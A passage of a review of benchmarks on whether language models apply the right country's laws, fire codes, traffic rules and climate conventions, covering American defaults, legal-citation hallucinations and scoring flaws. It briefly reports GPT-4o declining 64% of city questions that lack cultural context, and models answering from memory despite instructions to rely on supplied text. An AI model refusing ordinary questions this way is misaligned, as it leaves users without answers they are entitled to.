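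The wording of the prompts may matter more. The Chinese versions use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and some contain terms from mainland law. Two English prompts use the American spelling "labor", and another mentions value-added tax, which the United States doesn't have. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that the two versions differ in more than language, and they don't claim to have isolated the effect of language.

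### What an English speaker outside the United States can expect

Suppose someone in Nairobi types "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" into one of these models. Judging by the results without a system prompt, the most likely reply compares several countries, which may not include Kenya. About a quarter of replies give general principles, and another quarter describe the American system. Only 5 of the 420 English replies in this condition focused on a single country or region other than the United States or China.

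The risk also depends on the model. Across all three system prompts, GPT-5.4 used US rules in 25.0% of its English replies and Gemini 3 Flash in 53.9%. Both models were current in early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

Most people give more context than these prompts contain. A Kenyan worker might mention a salary in shillings, and a chatbot app may supply the user's location to the model. The audit measures what happens when such clues are missing.

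Setting the chatbot to British English may be a weak substitute for stating the country. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that models mostly write American English unless told otherwise, and that asking for British English reduces this tendency but does not always remove it. The study concerns how models write, not the laws they apply, so it supports this point only indirectly.

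### Tests that expect the answer to change

LocQA and the audit show what a model assumes without penalising it for not knowing something it was never told. Other benchmarks have a correct answer for each place and test whether the model changes its answer to match.

Roh, Ju and Lee (2025), in *XLQA*, used the language of the question to indicate the place. They had GPT-4.1 translate 3,000 English questions into seven other languages and search the web for answers suited to each language. One question asks how long it took to build the Twin Towers. The gold answer in English is about the World Trade Center, while the one in Korean is about the LG Twin Towers in Seoul.

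For 2,356 of the questions, the answer in at least one language differed from the English one. Roh and colleagues label these questions "locale-sensitive", but some of their examples don't depend on locale, such as who coaches the Toronto Raptors and who wrote the Book of Lamentations. The Raptors have the same coach whether a fan asks in English or Korean, so a different answer probably comes from an outdated page or a mistake. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many everyday questions depend on the locale.

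The benchmark also treats a language as if it identified a place, an assumption that Wang and Suresh warn developers against. A Korean speaker in New York who asks about the Twin Towers may well mean the World Trade Center, but the benchmark would mark a model wrong for giving that answer.

LocalNewsQA avoids this problem by asking everything in English. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, built it from 18,700 multiple-choice questions on 17 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica. Of these, 1,700 don't name a country and have different gold answers for two countries. The model answers each one twice, once for each country, which is named in a header above the question.

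One of these questions asks what a newspaper would probably call a programme for four- and five-year-olds. The gold answer is "JK-SK" (junior and senior kindergarten) for Canada and "Pre-K-K" for the United States, and both are among the four options.

Each pair gets two scores. An "exact pair" requires the model to choose the correct option both times. A "margin switch" ignores the other two options and requires only that the model rate the Canadian answer above the American one when the header names Canada, and the reverse when it names the United States.

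Scoring pairs exposes a model that ignores the header. If 100 questions each have a Canadian and an American version, a model that always gives the American answer gets half of the 200 answers right but none of the pairs.

Mukherjee and colleagues used the test to check whether models learn to tell countries apart better when their training articles are labelled with a web address, country and continent. They trained pairs of small models on the same news articles, one with these labels and one without. During the test, both models in a pair saw the country in the header.

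| Model size | Margin switches, trained without labels | Margin switches, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The labels helped a little, but even the best model in the table switched correctly on fewer than one pair in four. The researchers didn't repeat the training runs, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. The models are also tiny by 2026 standards, so the results are a poor guide to what Claude or GPT would do.

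LocalNewsQA leaves the country out of the question but supplies it in the header, so it doesn't measure the default locale. The question can also contain a clue, as when the kindergarten question begins with "A province", which points to Canada rather than the United States. A careful reader could get the Canadian version right without the header, but would then find the American version confusing.

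### American defaults in real queries

LocQA, the jurisdiction audit and LocalNewsQA use questions written for a test. *WildSEEK* instead has 3,077 questions that people asked chatbots in English, on subjects such as health, money and law. Under the rubric described earlier, a reply fails if the question gives no clue to the country and the reply presents American rules as the norm without a label or caveat. A reply passes if it correctly applies the rules of another country that the question pointed to, or if the answer is the same everywhere, as in biology or mathematics.

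The researchers illustrate this item with one reply to the question "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" The reply recommends the Internal Revenue Service (the US tax agency) and other American agencies, although the user never mentioned the United States.

The table shows how often three models failed on this item. Factual questions have an answer that can be checked against a single source, while analytical ones require comparison, judgement or advice.

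| Model | Factual, no web search | Factual, with search | Analytical, no web search | Analytical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

Without web search, the rates are well below the audit's, in which a quarter of English replies used US rules. This makes sense because many real questions contain a clue to the country or have the same answer everywhere.

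Web search reduced the failures for Gemini but roughly doubled them for Claude. English searches may return mainly American pages, which the model then summarises without saying where the rules apply. This is a guess, since the study didn't trace the failures to particular pages.

All of these rates are rough, because the item was hard to mark. Two of the researchers scored a sample independently, and their agreement (kappa) on this item was only 0.28, rising to 0.40 after discussion. This was the lowest agreement reported for any item. If a reply suggests earning money through DoorDash, an American delivery company, one person may see an American default and another just a familiar example.

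### Asking, stating the scope and inferring the place

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model use the country the user has named. If the user hasn't named one, it should ask, or briefly say that the rules vary. When it answers for one country, it should name that country at the start.

These remedies get different marks in the different tests. The table applies each test's rules to four possible replies:

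| Reply when the country is unknown | LocQA | Jurisdiction audit | Rubric for real queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule without a label | Raises US bias | US rules | Fails |
| US rule, clearly labelled as American | Raises US bias | US rules | Passes |
| Labelled rules for several countries, including the US | Raises US bias | Several countries | Passes |
| Question about the user's country | Doesn't raise US bias | No single country | Passes |

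A developer who optimises for a low LocQA score could produce a model that avoids mentioning the United States even when doing so would help. The rubric for real queries is closer to what a user needs, because it separates an American rule presented as universal from one clearly labelled as American.

Asking which country the user means is the safest way to avoid giving the wrong country's rules, but it requires an extra message from the user and becomes annoying if the model does it too often. In experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when the prompt gave no cultural context. Asking makes most sense when the answer is long and depends heavily on the country, as it does for questions about how to file a tax return.

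When a delay could do harm, stating which countries an answer covers is better than asking where the user is. Someone who asks for the emergency number needs it immediately, and "112 in Spain, 911 in Mexico" is more useful than a follow-up question. Naming the country also lets users notice when the model has assumed the wrong one. But if the model explains only the American rule, a Kenyan user still has to find the Kenyan rule elsewhere.

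Inferring the place takes the least effort for the user, and the experiment with local words suggests that models can do it from small clues. A mention of the NHS or a salary in Kenyan shillings is good evidence of which country's rules apply. Language alone is much weaker evidence, particularly for immigrants and for speakers of English, Spanish or French. If the model has only the language as evidence, it should still say which country it has assumed.

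Wang and Suresh didn't test these remedies with users. It would be useful to know how often people notice a label such as "in the United States", and whether those who do ask again about their own country or follow the advice anyway.

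## Laws, fire codes and traffic rules tested place by place

A model can identify the country a question is about and still get that country's rules wrong. Several studies test this by naming the place or showing it in a picture, then checking the model's answer against local rules.

### Legal problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

*Place Matters* compares how accurately three models cite the law of three cities. Comparing cities fairly is difficult because legal systems divide their rules differently. A test on California's single Family Code would have no exact counterpart in London, where the same family disputes may fall under the Children Act 1989, the Child Support Act 1991 or the Matrimonial Causes Act 1973.

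The researchers therefore borrowed functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts with a practical problem, such as a landlord who won't return a deposit, and compares how each legal system solves it.

The researchers took 100 problems from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people ask for legal help, with 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They shortened each problem and removed clues to the place, such as "DMV", an American name for the office that issues driving licences. They then set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney and gave all three versions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered each version ten times, and the researchers kept the most frequent reply, leaving 900 replies to check.

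A reply had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. They called a mismatch a minor hallucination if the summary was still accurate in most essential respects, and a major one otherwise.

In one Los Angeles problem, a tenant had waited 45 days for a deposit. The model correctly answered that California landlords have 21 days to return it, but cited paragraph (g)(1) of the relevant section instead of (h)(1). This was a minor hallucination. In a Sydney problem, someone facing a serious charge was thinking of fleeing before the final court date. The model answered that the court could proceed without them and issue an arrest warrant, and cited section 176(1) of a New South Wales act on the administration of sentences. This was a major hallucination, because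 that section is about offenders who challenge the loss of their parole.

The lawyers graded the citation and summary, not the advice, so the rates below don't measure how many people would have received wrong advice. The Californian tenant, for example, got the right deadline even though the model cited the wrong paragraph number.

| Model | Los Angeles: minor | Los Angeles: major | London: minor | London: major | Sydney: minor | Sydney: major |
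|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 13% | 18% | 40% | 17% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 25% | 21% | 36% | 19% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 34% | 13% | 36% | 9% | 54% |
| All three | 21% | 24% | 17% | 37% | 15% | 46% |

Overall, 45% of the replies for Los Angeles contained a hallucination, compared with 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Major hallucinations account for the whole difference, because minor ones were most common in Los Angeles. GPT-4o produced roughly three times as many major hallucinations for London as for Los Angeles.

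The researchers used a chi-square test to check whether the differences between cities could be due to chance. If the city made no difference, we would expect 161 hallucinations among the 300 replies for each city. The actual counts were 136, 164 and 183, giving a chi-square value of 14.99. If the replies were independent, differences this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The true probability is uncertain because all three models answered the same 100 problems, so the replies weren't fully independent. But major hallucinations also varied significantly by city for each model on its own.

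These figures understate how often Gemini hallucinates when it cites a law. It cited no law in a quarter of its replies, compared with 10 of GPT-4o's 300 replies and one of Claude's. The researchers kept these replies in the total without counting them as errors. Without them, Gemini's overall hallucination rate rises from 53% to 71%, while Claude's is 56% and GPT-4o's 54%. Excluding them doesn't change the order of the cities.

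The Australian results suggest that models are more accurate on national law than on state law. The models cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, 33 times, and 39% of those replies contained a hallucination. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times and never got it fully right. The researchers suspect that training data contains less text about smaller jurisdictions. This is plausible, but comparing two acts can't rule out other explanations, such as one act being harder to cite precisely.

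Functionalism makes the comparison fairer, but the problems came from r/legaladvice, where most people ask about American law, so the sample may leave out problems that are common in London, such as disputes over leasehold flats. All three cities are large and English-speaking, so the study can't show how much worse the models would do for a small country with little legal text online. The models date from late 2024, and a current chatbot that searches the web may cite provisions much more accurately.

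### Hong Kong's fire code

In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a single document, Hong Kong's *Code of Practice for Fire Safety in Buildings 2011*. They used its 2024 English version because Hong Kong's architects take their professional exams in English.

GPT-5 drafted the questions from excerpts of the code or from a description of what the researchers wanted. Two architects and a fire engineer, all registered and practising in Hong Kong, then corrected them. Two experts reviewed each question, and the researchers kept only those that both considered valid. The final set has 400 multiple-choice questions and 100 open ones.

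Qiu and colleagues ran the multiple-choice questions twice, once with a prompt that named the Hong Kong code and once without. These are the results for some of the 12 models:

| Model | Hong Kong code named | No place named |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (with extended reasoning) | 89.3% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen Plus | 79.5% | 81.8% |
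| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.0% | 60.8% |

Leaving out the code's name lowered scores by only 2.5 points on average. The models may have guessed that the questions were about Hong Kong, and many of the questions may also have the same answer almost everywhere. One is about whether an office can send people through a locked storeroom containing paper and solvents to reach the exit stairs. The answer marked correct is to reroute the escape path, which a careful reader could choose without knowing any Hong Kong law. If many questions are like this, that would also help explain how a small model like Llama 3.1 8B scored 77%.

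Even a question that depends on a local number may not test whether the model knows that number. One of the open questions asks whether a restaurant for 80 people can have a main exit door that swings inward. It can't, because Hong Kong requires doors serving more than 30 people to open in the direction of escape. A model applying a foreign code with a limit of 50 would give the same answer. Changing the capacity to 40 would make the question a much better test of the Hong Kong rule.

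The open questions were harder. Architects and fire engineers rated answers from five of the test runs without knowing which model had written them. Answers scored 100% if they were fully accurate, 60% if they left out critical information, 30% if they contained invented content, and 0% if they fundamentally misunderstood the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average accuracy, at 65.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B the lowest, at 57.4%. GPT-4.1 scored almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B, although it had scored 5 points higher on the multiple-choice questions.

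These ratings are rough. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of the 100 questions because the experts disagreed too much about the answers, and agreement on the rest was only moderate. Some raters became more sceptical once they knew an AI had written the text. But the experts consistently rated the answers higher for clarity than for accuracy, so a well-written answer about the code can still be wrong.

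Qiu and colleagues think that systems built for mainland China, such as CivilGPT and SiKong, would not be suitable for Hong Kong. Both systems specialise in mainland civil engineering and architecture, but Hong Kong has its own building rules. A system that has learned the mainland's required door width or maximum escape distance may confidently give the wrong figure for a Hong Kong building. This is a reasonable argument, but they tested neither system. General models from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Qwen Plus, trailed the leaders but scored about as well as GPT-4.1. Those scores are weak evidence about specialised mainland systems. A more direct test would be to ask SiKong matching questions on both codes and check whether its Hong Kong answers contain mainland figures.

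### South Korean fire law and the search for the right provision

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduced SearchFireSafety, a South Korean dataset that includes 876 questions people had sent to the National Fire Agency through a government website, along with officers' official answers. The officers usually cited the law they relied on, and the researchers matched these citations to a collection of 131 statutes and regulations.

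This collection contains the law as of 30 April 2025. The date matters because South Korea split its fire code into a performance code and a technical code in 2022. Chae and colleagues report that search engines often still rank the old version first, and that models trained on older text may repeat obsolete standards.

Finding the right provision can take several steps, because an act sets out a general duty and the decrees, rules and technical standards under it supply the details. One person asked how to measure the floor area of a storey with an open corridor, to find out whether the storey counted as a "windowless floor" and so needed extra fire equipment. The fire decree defines a windowless floor but refers to a building decree for how floor area is defined. A search for "windowless floor" easily finds the fire decree but may miss the building decree.

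Chae and colleagues divided the law into 4,467 short passages and tested how well search programs found the relevant ones. On average, the better of their two main programs returned 61.7% of the relevant passages in its first 20 results. Following the citations between laws raised this to 62.9%, and raised the weaker program's result from 57.7% to 62.3%. Even the best method missed more than a third of the relevant passages, so a chatbot that relies on such a search will often have to answer without all of the law it needs.

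The Hong Kong questions cover the fire code broadly and experts reviewed them, but GPT-5 wrote the first drafts. The Korean fire questions show what people actually ask and how officials answer. A Hong Kong version built from questions to the Buildings Department would probably be a better guide to everyday use.

### Traffic rules in six countries

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests whether models that can read images apply local traffic rules. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The prompt doesn't name the country, so the model has to work it out from clues such as signs and number plates.

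Ma and colleagues wrote a traffic-rule handbook for each country, with 20 short sections on topics such as speed limits, turning on red and road markings. They also listed 13 situations in which national rules or driving habits differ. A language model then used the handbooks and pictures to write questions whose wrong options might be correct elsewhere. For example, drivers may usually turn right on red in the United States but not in Japan. The researchers checked whether each question depended on local rules by swapping in another country's rules.

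They tested seven small open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The best of them without any rule in the prompt was InternVL3-8B, with these results:

| Country | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Region | Average without a rule | Average with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 87.3% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 43.3% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| United States | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.0% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 81.8% |
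| Singapore | 80.1% | 70.4% | 80.4% | 33.3% | 66.1% | 76.0% |
| China | 75.3% | 67.2% | 64.7% | 48.6% | 64.0% | 73.0% |
| United Kingdom | 84.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% | 33.8% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Japan | 17.6% | 62.9% | 84.5% | 27.1% | 48.0% | 78.7% |

Perception questions are about what the scene contains, prediction questions about what will happen next, and planning questions about what the driver should do. Region questions are about a rule or sign that may not be visible in the picture. The averages in the table weight the four tasks equally.

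Japan's low average comes mainly from the perception questions, on which five of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests a shared mistake. Ma and colleagues give the example of Japan's stop sign, which is an inverted red triangle instead of an octagon. Road signs dominate the Japanese questions, so many of them may test the same few facts. On planning questions, InternVL3-8B did better for Japan than for any other country, so the 48% doesn't show that the model generally knows Japanese traffic rules badly.

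A model can recognise a country and still get its rules wrong. In one example, InternVL3-8B had to choose the local school warning sign for pictures from four countries. It identified each country from clues such as Indian auto-rickshaws and Chinese number plates, but chose a yellow diamond every time, which was wrong for Britain, India and China.

### Gold answers that depend on Wikipedia

The handbooks draw on Wikipedia's traffic pages and earlier studies of driving, so the gold answers are only as accurate as these sources. If a handbook gives the wrong rule, a model that answers with the actual law will be marked wrong. Supplying that handbook clause in the prompt would then raise the model's score by giving it the wrong answer.

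Human experts can catch some of these errors, but they reviewed only about 10% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the rest, after the researchers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with the experts on 91% of the sample. Most of the faults it found involved the pictures, such as a misread traffic light. A reviewer who compares a question with the handbook may also approve an answer that follows the handbook but not the law.

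A national handbook also can't give a single correct answer for rules that vary within a country. According to the American handbook, whether drivers may turn right on red depends on the state and locality, so the correct answer may differ between American cities.

Rules also change. The Japanese handbook gives a default limit of 60 km/h on ordinary roads. On 1 September 2026, Japan lowered the limit to 30 km/h on residential roads with no centre line or speed sign, which make up about 70% of the country's ordinary roads, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Lower Residential Road Speed Limit to 30 kph Tues*. A model that gives the new limit for such a road would contradict the handbook.

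None of this shows that many of the gold answers are wrong. Wikipedia is probably right about which side of the road people drive on and what a Japanese stop sign looks like. But Ma and colleagues could make the answers much easier to trust by citing the national traffic code for each one, with the date they checked it.

### Traffic rules that transfer

Many traffic rules are nearly the same across countries. For *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) chose 34 Russian signs that impose a mandatory rule and looked for equivalents in other countries. They counted any sign, road marking or combination of the two that imposed the same rule.

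| Country | Share of the 34 signs with an equivalent |
|---|---|
| Turkey | 100% |
| United Kingdom | 97% |
| Italy | 94% |
| Germany | 91% |
| China | 91% |
| France | 84% |

Smirnova and colleagues report an average of 92% for countries in the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, a 1968 treaty that standardises signs. This matches the average for Germany, France, Italy and Turkey. The British and Chinese figures, which they appear to count separately, are just as high, so the treaty may not be the main reason for the overlap.

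This result seems to conflict with the large differences between countries in GeoDrive-Bench because the two projects selected opposite kinds of rules. Ma and colleagues looked for situations in which countries differ. Smirnova and colleagues left out warning signs and restrictions tied to a time or type of vehicle, which may vary more. They also counted only rules shown on signs, so the 92% doesn't cover default speed limits or turning on red without a sign.

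Countries can share a traffic rule but use different signs for it. Drivers must stop at a stop sign in both Japan and the United States, but a model that has only learned to recognise the octagon may miss the Japanese triangle. TrafficSignBench tests driving software in a simulator, not language models, so the overlap shows only that the rules are similar. A separate test would be needed to show whether a model can apply in Turkey what it learned about German signs.

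### Indian financial rules with the text supplied

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, introduced IndiaFinBench, which tests whether models can use a rule they are given. Each of its 406 questions comes with a passage from India's securities regulator or central bank and instructions to answer from that passage alone. One annotator experienced in Indian financial regulation wrote all the questions, using 34 documents.

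| Task | Questions | Average score of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two passages contradict each other | 62 | 91.5% |
| Finding the rule, threshold or scope in a passage | 174 | 84.0% |
| Working out the order of events or which version applied | 78 | 77.8% |
| Calculating with figures in the text | 92 | 67.2% |

The contradiction score is less impressive than it looks, because "No" is the correct answer to 53 of the 62 questions. A program that always answered "No" would score 85.5%. Calculation was the hardest task. One question asks for the largest dividend a small bank may pay, which requires finding the right figures and combining them correctly.

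Some of the lost marks come from the marking program. It accepts a reply that matches the wording of the gold answer exactly or closely, or that contains exactly the same set of numbers. A correct reply that shows its working may therefore fail because it contains extra numbers. For this reason, Pall also had phi4-mini, a small language model, mark the replies to all questions except the contradiction questions.

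| Model | Marking program | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.1% | 92.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came tenth of the 12 models with the marking program and first with the judge. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, not significantly different from zero. Reply length doesn't appear to explain the difference. Once Pall accounted for the task and model, length didn't predict which rejected answers the judge would accept. The judge also makes mistakes, so neither method gives the true score.

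A university-educated adult with no background in finance or law also answered 60 of the harder questions and scored 80.0%, compared with 85.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model on those questions. This person got all 11 rule-finding questions right. One person is too small a sample to compare people with models, but the perfect score on rule-finding suggests that this part of the benchmark requires careful reading more than knowledge of Indian finance. A high score is therefore useful evidence for a bank that gives a model the relevant circular, but little evidence of how the model would answer without one.

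### Missing knowledge and misapplied rules

*Place Matters* and the Hong Kong fire test have the opposite limitation. They don't supply the law, so a wrong answer could mean that the model never learned the rule or failed to apply it. SearchFireSafety and GeoDrive-Bench help separate these failures by asking the same questions with and without the relevant text. GPT-4o wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions for the Korean test, each requiring two linked passages of law.

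| Test | Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean fire law | GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% |
| Korean fire law | Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% |
| Traffic in six countries | InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 77.2% |
| Traffic in six countries | Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 77.7% |

Giving GPT-4o the Korean law raised its score by 18.6 points, a rough measure of the knowledge it lacked. It still got 14.8% of the questions wrong, which roughly shows how often it failed to apply the law. Lucky guesses in the test without the law make the knowledge gap look smaller than it is, and any errors in the answer key make failures to apply the law look more common than they are.

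In the traffic test, supplying the rule may also reveal part of the answer. InternVL3-8B scored 48.5% with neither the picture nor the rule and 65.5% with only the rule, so the rule must have helped it eliminate some options even though it had no scene to apply the rule to. Adding the picture raised the score by another 12 points.

Ma and colleagues also tried supplying an unrelated clause from the same country's handbook. Across all the questions, InternVL3-8B's accuracy was 77.2% with the correct clause, 57.0% with the unrelated one, and 57.4% when it reasoned step by step with no rule. The unrelated clause therefore did little harm on average, and the drop from 77.2% mainly shows how much the correct clause had helped. Ma and colleagues instead conclude from the drop that models trust a supplied rule without checking whether it fits the scene.

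Most users don't have the correct clause to hand, so the model has to find it. When given a country's whole handbook instead of the selected clause, InternVL3-8B did just as well, but Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 77.7% to 61.5%. Every model improved with web search on *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams from 2026. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and Sugiura and colleagues conclude that a model's stored knowledge remains valuable even when it can look things up.

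A search may also return only part of the law. Chae and colleagues simulated this by withholding one of the two passages and adding the option "Cannot be determined with the given information", which then counted as the correct answer. GPT-4o chose it 72.1% of the time, and the other four models 43% to 54%. Further training on legal text made the two Qwen models they tried more accurate when given both passages or neither, but less likely to choose this option when one was missing.

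Chae and colleagues treat the other answers as hallucinations, which is too harsh because GPT-4o could sometimes have supplied the missing rule from memory. It answered two thirds of the questions correctly with no text. Extra legal training would make this more common. These answers still break the instruction to rely on the text, and a user can't easily tell a remembered rule from an invented one. Recording how often these answers were correct would show how much of the problem is invention and how much is a failure to follow the instruction.

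## Climate, seasons and farm advice

July is a summer month in Britain, a winter month in Australia and part of the monsoon in India. A question about "the summer" or "the planting season" can therefore have several correct answers, depending on the country. INCLUDE-2.0 calls such questions region-conditional.

### Seasons, cyclones and heatwaves

Weather services in Europe and North America usually divide the year into four seasons of three whole months, with spring running from March to May. Australia uses the same blocks of months but starts spring in September. Some calendars change seasons at the solstices and equinoxes instead. In Britain, 8 December is in winter if seasons follow whole months, but in autumn if they change at the solstices and equinoxes.

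The India Meteorological Department divides the year into four seasons: winter (January and February), the hot season (March to May), the southwest monsoon (June to September) and the post-monsoon season (October to December). A model that calls July the height of summer would mislead someone in Delhi, where the rains have usually arrived by then and the hottest weeks are over.

The year a storm is counted in also depends on the ocean. Kitamoto, Dzik and Faure (2024), in *Machine Learning for the Digital Typhoon Dataset*, compiled satellite images of storms from the western North Pacific, where the cyclone year runs from January to December, and from around Australia, where it runs from July to June. Most Australian cyclones form between November and April, so a calendar year would split each season. A cyclone off Queensland in December 2023 belongs to the same season as one in February 2024,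 so the question "How many storms were there in the 2024 season?" covers different months in Australia than in Japan. The two countries' weather agencies may also grade storms differently, so Kitamoto and colleagues applied the Japanese wind-speed thresholds to both sets of images.

Heatwaves have no single definition, as *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a benchmark for weather-forecasting programs, acknowledges. Three recent works use three different rules:

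| Work | Rule for a heatwave |
|---|---|
| *Heatwave-Related Mortality Across Indian Cities Under Future Climate Scenarios* (2026) | Daily maximum of at least 40 °C on the plains, 37 °C on the coast or 30 °C in the hills |
| *Extreme Weather Bench* | Temperature above the 85th percentile |
| *TailWeather* (2026) | Daily maximum above the local 90th percentile for the time of year, at least three days in a row |

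The Indian thresholds come from the India Meteorological Department, whose full rule also depends on how far the temperature is above normal. The 90th percentile is the temperature that only one day in ten exceeds. *TailWeather*, a dataset for training forecasting programs, compares each day with days from the same part of the year between 1991 and 2020. Under its rule, three unusually mild days in January can count as a heatwave even if the temperature never passes 15 °C. A test question about heatwaves therefore has to state both the country and the definition.

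### When to sow

Sowing dates depend on the local climate. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of an advice system for Ghanaian farmers, describes two cropping seasons, a major one from April to August and a minor one from September to November. A maize farmer in Ghana's Ashanti region can therefore sow at two times of year, while one in Iowa sows in spring. If a model answers "April or May" to both, its advice is good for Iowa but leaves out Ghana's minor season. A farmer in south-eastern Australia who followed the same advice would sow just before winter.

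Even the right local calendar may not be enough to determine the correct planting date. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who phones an advice service because the usual rain has not come. The service transcribes her spoken Swahili, translates it into English, and retrieves a weather forecast and planting advice for Kenyan beans. A language model combines the two into an answer, which she hears in Swahili. Her best planting date depends on the forecast, so a benchmark's reference answer written last year could be wrong this year.

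### No benchmark for climate conventions

No published benchmark appears to test whether language models use the right seasons, cyclone year or heatwave definition for a user's country. The closest tests either assume one calendar or measure something else.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 short questions about seasons to study how models represent dates internally. In one question, three people do the same job on a lawn, one on 8 December, one on 30 April and one on 27 June, and the model has to name the only one who did it in fall. If the seasons change at the solstices and equinoxes, the answer is the person with the December date in the United States and the person with the April date in Australia. By the American calendar of whole months, nobody qualifies, because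 December is already winter. The question names no country, so a model that applied Australian seasons would presumably be marked wrong. This would matter if someone reused the questions to compare models, though it doesn't affect what Tiblias and colleagues were studying.

*TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) asked models to infer the season, month, country and other details from 1,455 photographs, and set the correct season according to the hemisphere. But only 137 of the photographs (9%) come from the southern hemisphere, and the published counts by continent include none from Africa or Oceania. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest of the models on season, with 65.8%, compared with 86.6% for people with degrees in geology or geography.

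These scores mostly measure how well a model interprets shadows, snow and leaves. The breakdown by season also looks doubtful. Wasi and colleagues report that every model had zero accuracy for autumn, although even guessing should get some photographs right. Their dataset uses the label "Fall", so the program that produced the breakdown may have searched for the wrong word.

### July temperatures at 15,395 places

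The most detailed study of what language models have learned about local climates covers temperatures, not conventions such as which months count as summer. A model could recall that July in Buenos Aires averages about 11 °C and still call July a summer month, so the results below don't show whether models know the local seasons.

*Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether models could recall a climate normal, the average of a weather variable at a place over a standard period, usually 30 years. The researchers asked for the mean July air temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 points on land, spaced one degree of latitude and longitude apart. The prompt gave the coordinates and, where available, the country, region and nearest city. The models, which could not look anything up, answered each question ten times. The researchers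 compared the average answer with ERA5, a global dataset that estimates past conditions by combining weather observations with a physical model.

The main measure was the root-mean-square error. Suppose the true temperatures at three places are 20, 25 and 10 °C, and a model answers 21, 24 and 15. Its errors are +1, −1 and +5. Their squares are 1, 1 and 25, which average 9, so the root-mean-square error is the square root of 9, or 3 °C. Two of the three answers were only one degree off, but squaring gives large errors extra weight. The bias is the plain average of the errors, here +1.7 °C, and shows whether a model tends to answer too warm or too cold.

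GPT-5 had the lowest root-mean-square error, 3.49 °C, and most models had errors between 3 and 6 °C. A 70-billion-parameter version of ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate texts, had the highest error, 10.20 °C. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

GPT-5's errors rose steeply with altitude:

| Height above sea level | Share of points | Root-mean-square error | Bias |
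|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 m | 60.5% | 1.93 °C | −0.14 °C |
| 500–1,000 m | 19.2% | 2.30 °C | +0.61 °C |
| 1,000–1,500 m | 10.3% | 3.11 °C | +1.50 °C |
| 1,500–2,000 m | 3.9% | 5.23 °C | +3.76 °C |
| 2,000–2,500 m | 2.3% | 8.49 °C | +7.27 °C |
| 2,500–3,000 m | 1.4% | 11.66 °C | +10.64 °C |
| Above 3,000 m | 2.6% | 11.2 to 12.4 °C | +8.6 to +10.9 °C |

The points above 1,500 m make up only a tenth of the total but account for about two thirds of GPT-5's squared error. For the other nine tenths, the table implies a root-mean-square error of about 2.2 °C. The overall figure of 3.49 °C therefore overstates the error for most lowland places and greatly understates it for the high mountains.

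The paper contradicts itself on whether GPT-5's temperature answers are too warm or too cold. The text describes a cold bias in all the GPT-5 models, but the results table lists a warm bias of +0.88 °C for GPT-5. The figures by height support the table, because their average, weighted by the number of points in each band, is about +0.9 °C. The smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano do have a cold bias.

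### Place names and warming

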